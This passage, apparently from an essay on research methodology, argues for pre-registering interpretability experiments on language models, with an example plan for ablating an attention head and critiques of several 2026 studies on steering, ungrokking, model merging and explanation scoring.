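| Prompts | 120 cities that were not in the pilot, at most four per state, in an attached list. |
| Exclusions | Capitals of more than one token, and prompts that the clean model gets wrong. No exclusions based on an ablated run. |
| Answer tokens | The capital with a leading space. The rival is the capital of a partner state, also in the list. |
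| Primary readout | The fall in the logit difference, minus the average fall from ablating each other head in layer 15. |
| Secondary readouts | Flip rate, which enters the decision, and KL divergence, which doesn't. |
| Validity checks | α = 0 reproduces the clean logits. Inserting the partner city's residual stream at layer 10 changes at least 80% of answers. Accuracy on opposites falls by less than 5 points. |
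| Smallest effect that matters | 0.5 logits for the primary readout, 10% for the flip rate. |
| Saturation rule | If fewer than 30 prompts have a clean lead below 2 logits, the share of the lead removed replaces the flip rate in the decision, with a threshold of 25%. Report both. |

The lead in the last row is the correct token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The share removed is the average fall in this lead divided by its average clean value, so it is a graded counterpart of the flip rate. The switch depends only on the clean run, and the plan specifies the replacement, so the researcher has no choice to make after seeing the effect. The primary readout needs no such rule because a logit difference doesn't saturate.

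If a validity check fails, the result is unscoreable. Otherwise the decision depends on the 95% interval for the primary readout and on the flip rate.

| Interval for the primary readout | Flip rate below 10% | Flip rate of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above 0.5 | The head contributes, but the model rarely needs it | The head contributes, and the model often needs it |
| Entirely between −0.5 and 0.5 | Any contribution is too small to matter, unless a backup hides it | Claim not supported; report what the new answers are |
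| Entirely below −0.5 | The head works against the right state | The head works against the right state; report what the new answers are |
| Anything else | Inconclusive | Inconclusive about the state, although answers change |

The thresholds also determine how large the study must be. If the effects have a standard deviation of 1 logit, 120 independent prompts give an interval of about ±0.18 logits. The true effect must then be about 0.76 logits to give an 80% chance that the whole interval lies above 0.5. Because cities in the same state share an answer, the analysis should resample states, which will probably make the interval wider.

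A plan also needs numbers in place of phrases such as "little change". Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, registered a prediction that an edit would leave unrelated abilities "within noise", but did not define the phrase until they came to score the prediction. They chose 0.05 either way before computing the verdict and recorded the decision. For another part of the study, they wrote a second scoring program directly from the text of the plan and required it to agree with the first on made-up results before they read any real ones. A test like this finds errors in the code and ambiguous sentences in the plan.

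### Two readouts for one wrong sign

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does everything else correctly. They tested five open models on determinants and integrals. They used a first batch of 1,000 cases to choose the layers and set the thresholds. They then froze a plan for each model, with six predictions and a numerical criterion for nearly every one, and scored the predictions on a separate batch of 2,253 cases.

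The main intervention takes the difference between the output vectors of the minus and plus tokens, rescales it to a direction d of length one, and subtracts it from the outputs h of two late layers:

h ← h − α(h·d)d

At α = 1 this projects the direction out, and at α = 3 it pushes the same amount further twice over. Agarwal and colleagues measured the lead of the sign the model had written over the opposite sign, and also counted how often the opposite sign took over. These are the results at α = 3 for new determinant errors in which the written sign was ahead to begin with (for Qwen, only errors with a wrong minus):

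| Model | Average change in lead, in logits | Signs flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | −3.3 | 18 of 66 (27%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −5.5 | 46 of 80 (58%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −7.2 | 71 of 163 (44%) |
| Phi-4-14B | −8.0 | 6 of 145 (4%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −8.1 | 6 of 25 (24%) |

Phi is one of the two most affected models when judged by the lead but by far the least affected when judged by flips, because it starts so far ahead. On determinants in the first batch, its median lead was 17.8 logits, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 for Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted in their plan for Phi that at most 10% of signs would flip, so the low flip rate counted as a successful prediction. If they had chosen the readout after seeing the results, they could have argued for either conclusion about Phi.

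Of the 29 predictions with a success criterion, 23 succeeded, five narrowly missed and one clearly failed. Some tests were harder than others. Mistral's flip rate had to reach 20% on determinants, whereas Qwen's lead only had to fall steadily with the dose while a random direction had no effect. Much of that fall follows from arithmetic, because the intervention removes the direction that the lead measures. One success, for Llama, was an addition to the plan that the paper labels exploratory. Scoring also differed between plans. Mistral and Phi both passed the test of when the sign appears on determinants and missed it on integrals, but Phi's result counted as a success because the two tasks were scored together, while Mistral's counted as a near miss.

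Gemma accounts for four of the five near misses. According to the paper's record of the registration, the plan fixed layers 55 and 58, and the new cases then pointed to 58 and 60. Agarwal and colleagues kept the planned layers and accepted the weaker scores. However, the main text calls 58 and 60 the frozen layers. Gemma's one successful prediction also has 18 reported flips, the same total as a run that another appendix places at layers 58 and 60. Readers have to check the frozen file to learn which layers that prediction concerned, so it matters that the file is public.

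### Predictions that no result can settle

Li and Sreedhar trained small language models that learned a rule and then lost it in the same training run. One model learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", but later went back to "he", which was more common in its training text. They registered 42 predictions about when this happens and whether editing the training text can cause or prevent it. Of these, 22 passed, 12 failed and eight could not be scored. So 52% of all predictions passed, or 65% of those that could be scored, and anyone who reports only one of these figures should say which.

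Li and Sreedhar did not score a prediction if it failed a validity check they had fixed in advance. One check required the margin between the log-probabilities of "she" and "he" to reach at least 0.5 nats at some point in training, since a model that never clearly preferred "she" can't show the preference disappearing. Another required edits to the training text to leave unrelated abilities intact. In one experiment, they changed 64.5% of the relevant uses of "she" to "he". All three models lost the rule, as predicted, but two also lost unrelated abilities, so they did not count the prediction as a success. The checks are more convincing because they ruled out an apparent success, rather than only excusing failures.

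They also registered seven falsifiers, which are results that would count against a whole group of predictions, and two of these occurred. A third concerned whether restoring the evidence for "she" works better early in training. It could not have occurred because it required valid margins from at least two models, and only one of the three that received the evidence early had one. The paper lists this falsifier as untriggered, with a note about the missing measurements. A separate category for falsifiers that the data couldn't test would be clearer.

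Li and Sreedhar also banned training more models once they had read a verdict, so that they couldn't keep adding models until a prediction passed. They trained another set of models with different random starting values and left it unevaluated at publication so that they could test two further predictions on it later.

### Plans that change or stop

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, kept six versions of the study's plan and logged every change. The study concerns model merging, which adds the weight changes from two specialized models to the model they both started from. Merged models sometimes stop working, and researchers often blame interference, the part of the merged model's activations that isn't the sum of the two separate changes. Zhu removed this part, and performance did not recover in any of the registered tests. This null result, the paper's main finding,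 is more credible because Zhu had set the standard for a successful repair beforehand and couldn't raise it afterwards.

Zhu also recorded confidence levels for some predictions. For example, Zhu gave a 55% chance to the prediction that one region of a grid would show at least twice the effect of another. It failed, with measured ratios between 1.005 and 1.010. Readers can use such estimates to see which failures were surprising.

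Keeping versions lets researchers respond to what they learn, but readers need to know how many predictions they made and which version each one came from. Zhu reports 81 predictions in the abstract but refers to "all fourteen" in the reproducibility statement. The figures may cover different stages, but a success rate needs one clear total. Some of the frozen rules were also weak. One kind of test required three training runs to agree on the direction of an effect, and Zhu acknowledges that this would happen by chance one time in eight.

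In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) asked whether Qwen2.5-7B represents "next" and "previous" in a way that carries over from numbers to letters. The model first had to pass a screen showing that it could do the tasks. It failed the strict version of the screen, so Shan cancelled the causal stage. This was the right decision, because Shan would have learned little from intervening on tasks the model can't do, whatever the readout.

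Shan then registered a new causal stage with 36 candidate transfers, each with its own screen. The intervention took the difference between the activations for "previous" and "next" on a number and added it to the activations for a letter. For the letter i, this should move the answer from j towards h. The readout was a margin between whole answers, each including the token that ends it. Shan used one set of data to choose the layers and kept a second set inaccessible until those choices were final.

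| Stage | Passed the screen | Passed the causal test |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 12 of 36 | 5 |
| Second set | 6 of 36 | 3 |

Only one of the 36 candidates passed both times, with a p-value of 0.0069 in the second set after Holm's correction for all 36. Candidates that failed the screen stayed in the correction with a p-value of 1, so their failure couldn't make the test easier for the others.

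The second set is less independent than a set of new cities would be, because each domain has only 16 items and both sets use all of them. Shan later repeated the test of the successful candidate with different software and got the same estimates, which is good evidence that the code was right. But the repetition used the same model and data, so it adds no evidence about whether the effect would appear elsewhere.

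### Objections to pre-registration

Much interpretability research is exploratory. Before looking inside a model, a researcher may not know which head to ablate or even which concept to look for, so a plan written then would be mostly guesses. The usual solution is to split the data, explore freely in one part, and register a test to run on the other. Agarwal and colleagues got all their predictions from exploring their first batch.

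Splitting the cases into exploration and test sets is easy when new prompts are simple to write, but harder when the behavior is rare. Gemma produced only 218 usable sign errors on 4,050 determinant problems. Qwen produced only 36 on integrals, which left ten for exploration and 26 for the test. With so few cases, it may be better to publish the whole study as exploratory and leave the test to a later study.

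Another objection is that a rigid plan can lock in a bad measure. Li and Sreedhar theorized that a rule survives training if the text contains enough evidence for it relative to the evidence against it, and they preregistered a program to count both. The program recognized only single-token names, so it found no cases for girls' names in web text. Both predictions based on these counts failed. A simpler count fitted the theory much better. By that count, the two rules about gender that the models lost were the only ones with more evidence against them than for them.

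They reported the two failures and described the simpler count without treating it as a success. They will test it properly on the models they haven't yet evaluated. They may well believe the simpler count's result, but they don't claim it because anyone with several ways of counting can find one that fits their hypothesis. Printing the tokens in a pilot would have revealed the fault before it entered the plan.

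A registered study can include unplanned analyses if the paper labels them. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that simple rules that ignore the explanation could do well on tests that grade explanations of learned features. In one registered analysis, always predicting activity at the middle token gave a correlation of 0.732 with the real activity. Predicting it at the best position gave 0.760, and Chen labelled that position as chosen after seeing the data. The difference of 0.028 gives an idea of how much choosing the position afterwards could inflate the correlation.

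An unplanned analysis can also weaken the main result. In Chen's registered comparison, a rule that checked only whether the middle token was marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for language models that had read the explanation. But the stored data didn't include the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. In a later, unplanned check, Chen placed the uncertain marks at random. The rule's accuracy fell to 0.880, and the rule no longer beat the language models on significantly more runs (p = 0.16). A strict ban on unplanned analyses would have kept this check out of the paper.

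The case for publishing open code and many readouts instead of registering one is strong when the readouts agree. A table of every reasonable readout shows more than a single number chosen in advance, and if the model is public, anyone can repeat the ablation with another measure, though open code helps only if someone runs it. When the readouts disagree, the table shows that the choice matters but not which readout answers the question, and the authors can still choose which one goes in the abstract.

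The two approaches work well together, since a researcher can register one primary readout and publish all the others beside it. Registering a readout adds little if every sensible readout shows a large effect in the same direction. It helps most in cases like Phi's, where the lead falls by 8 logits but almost every answer stays the same.
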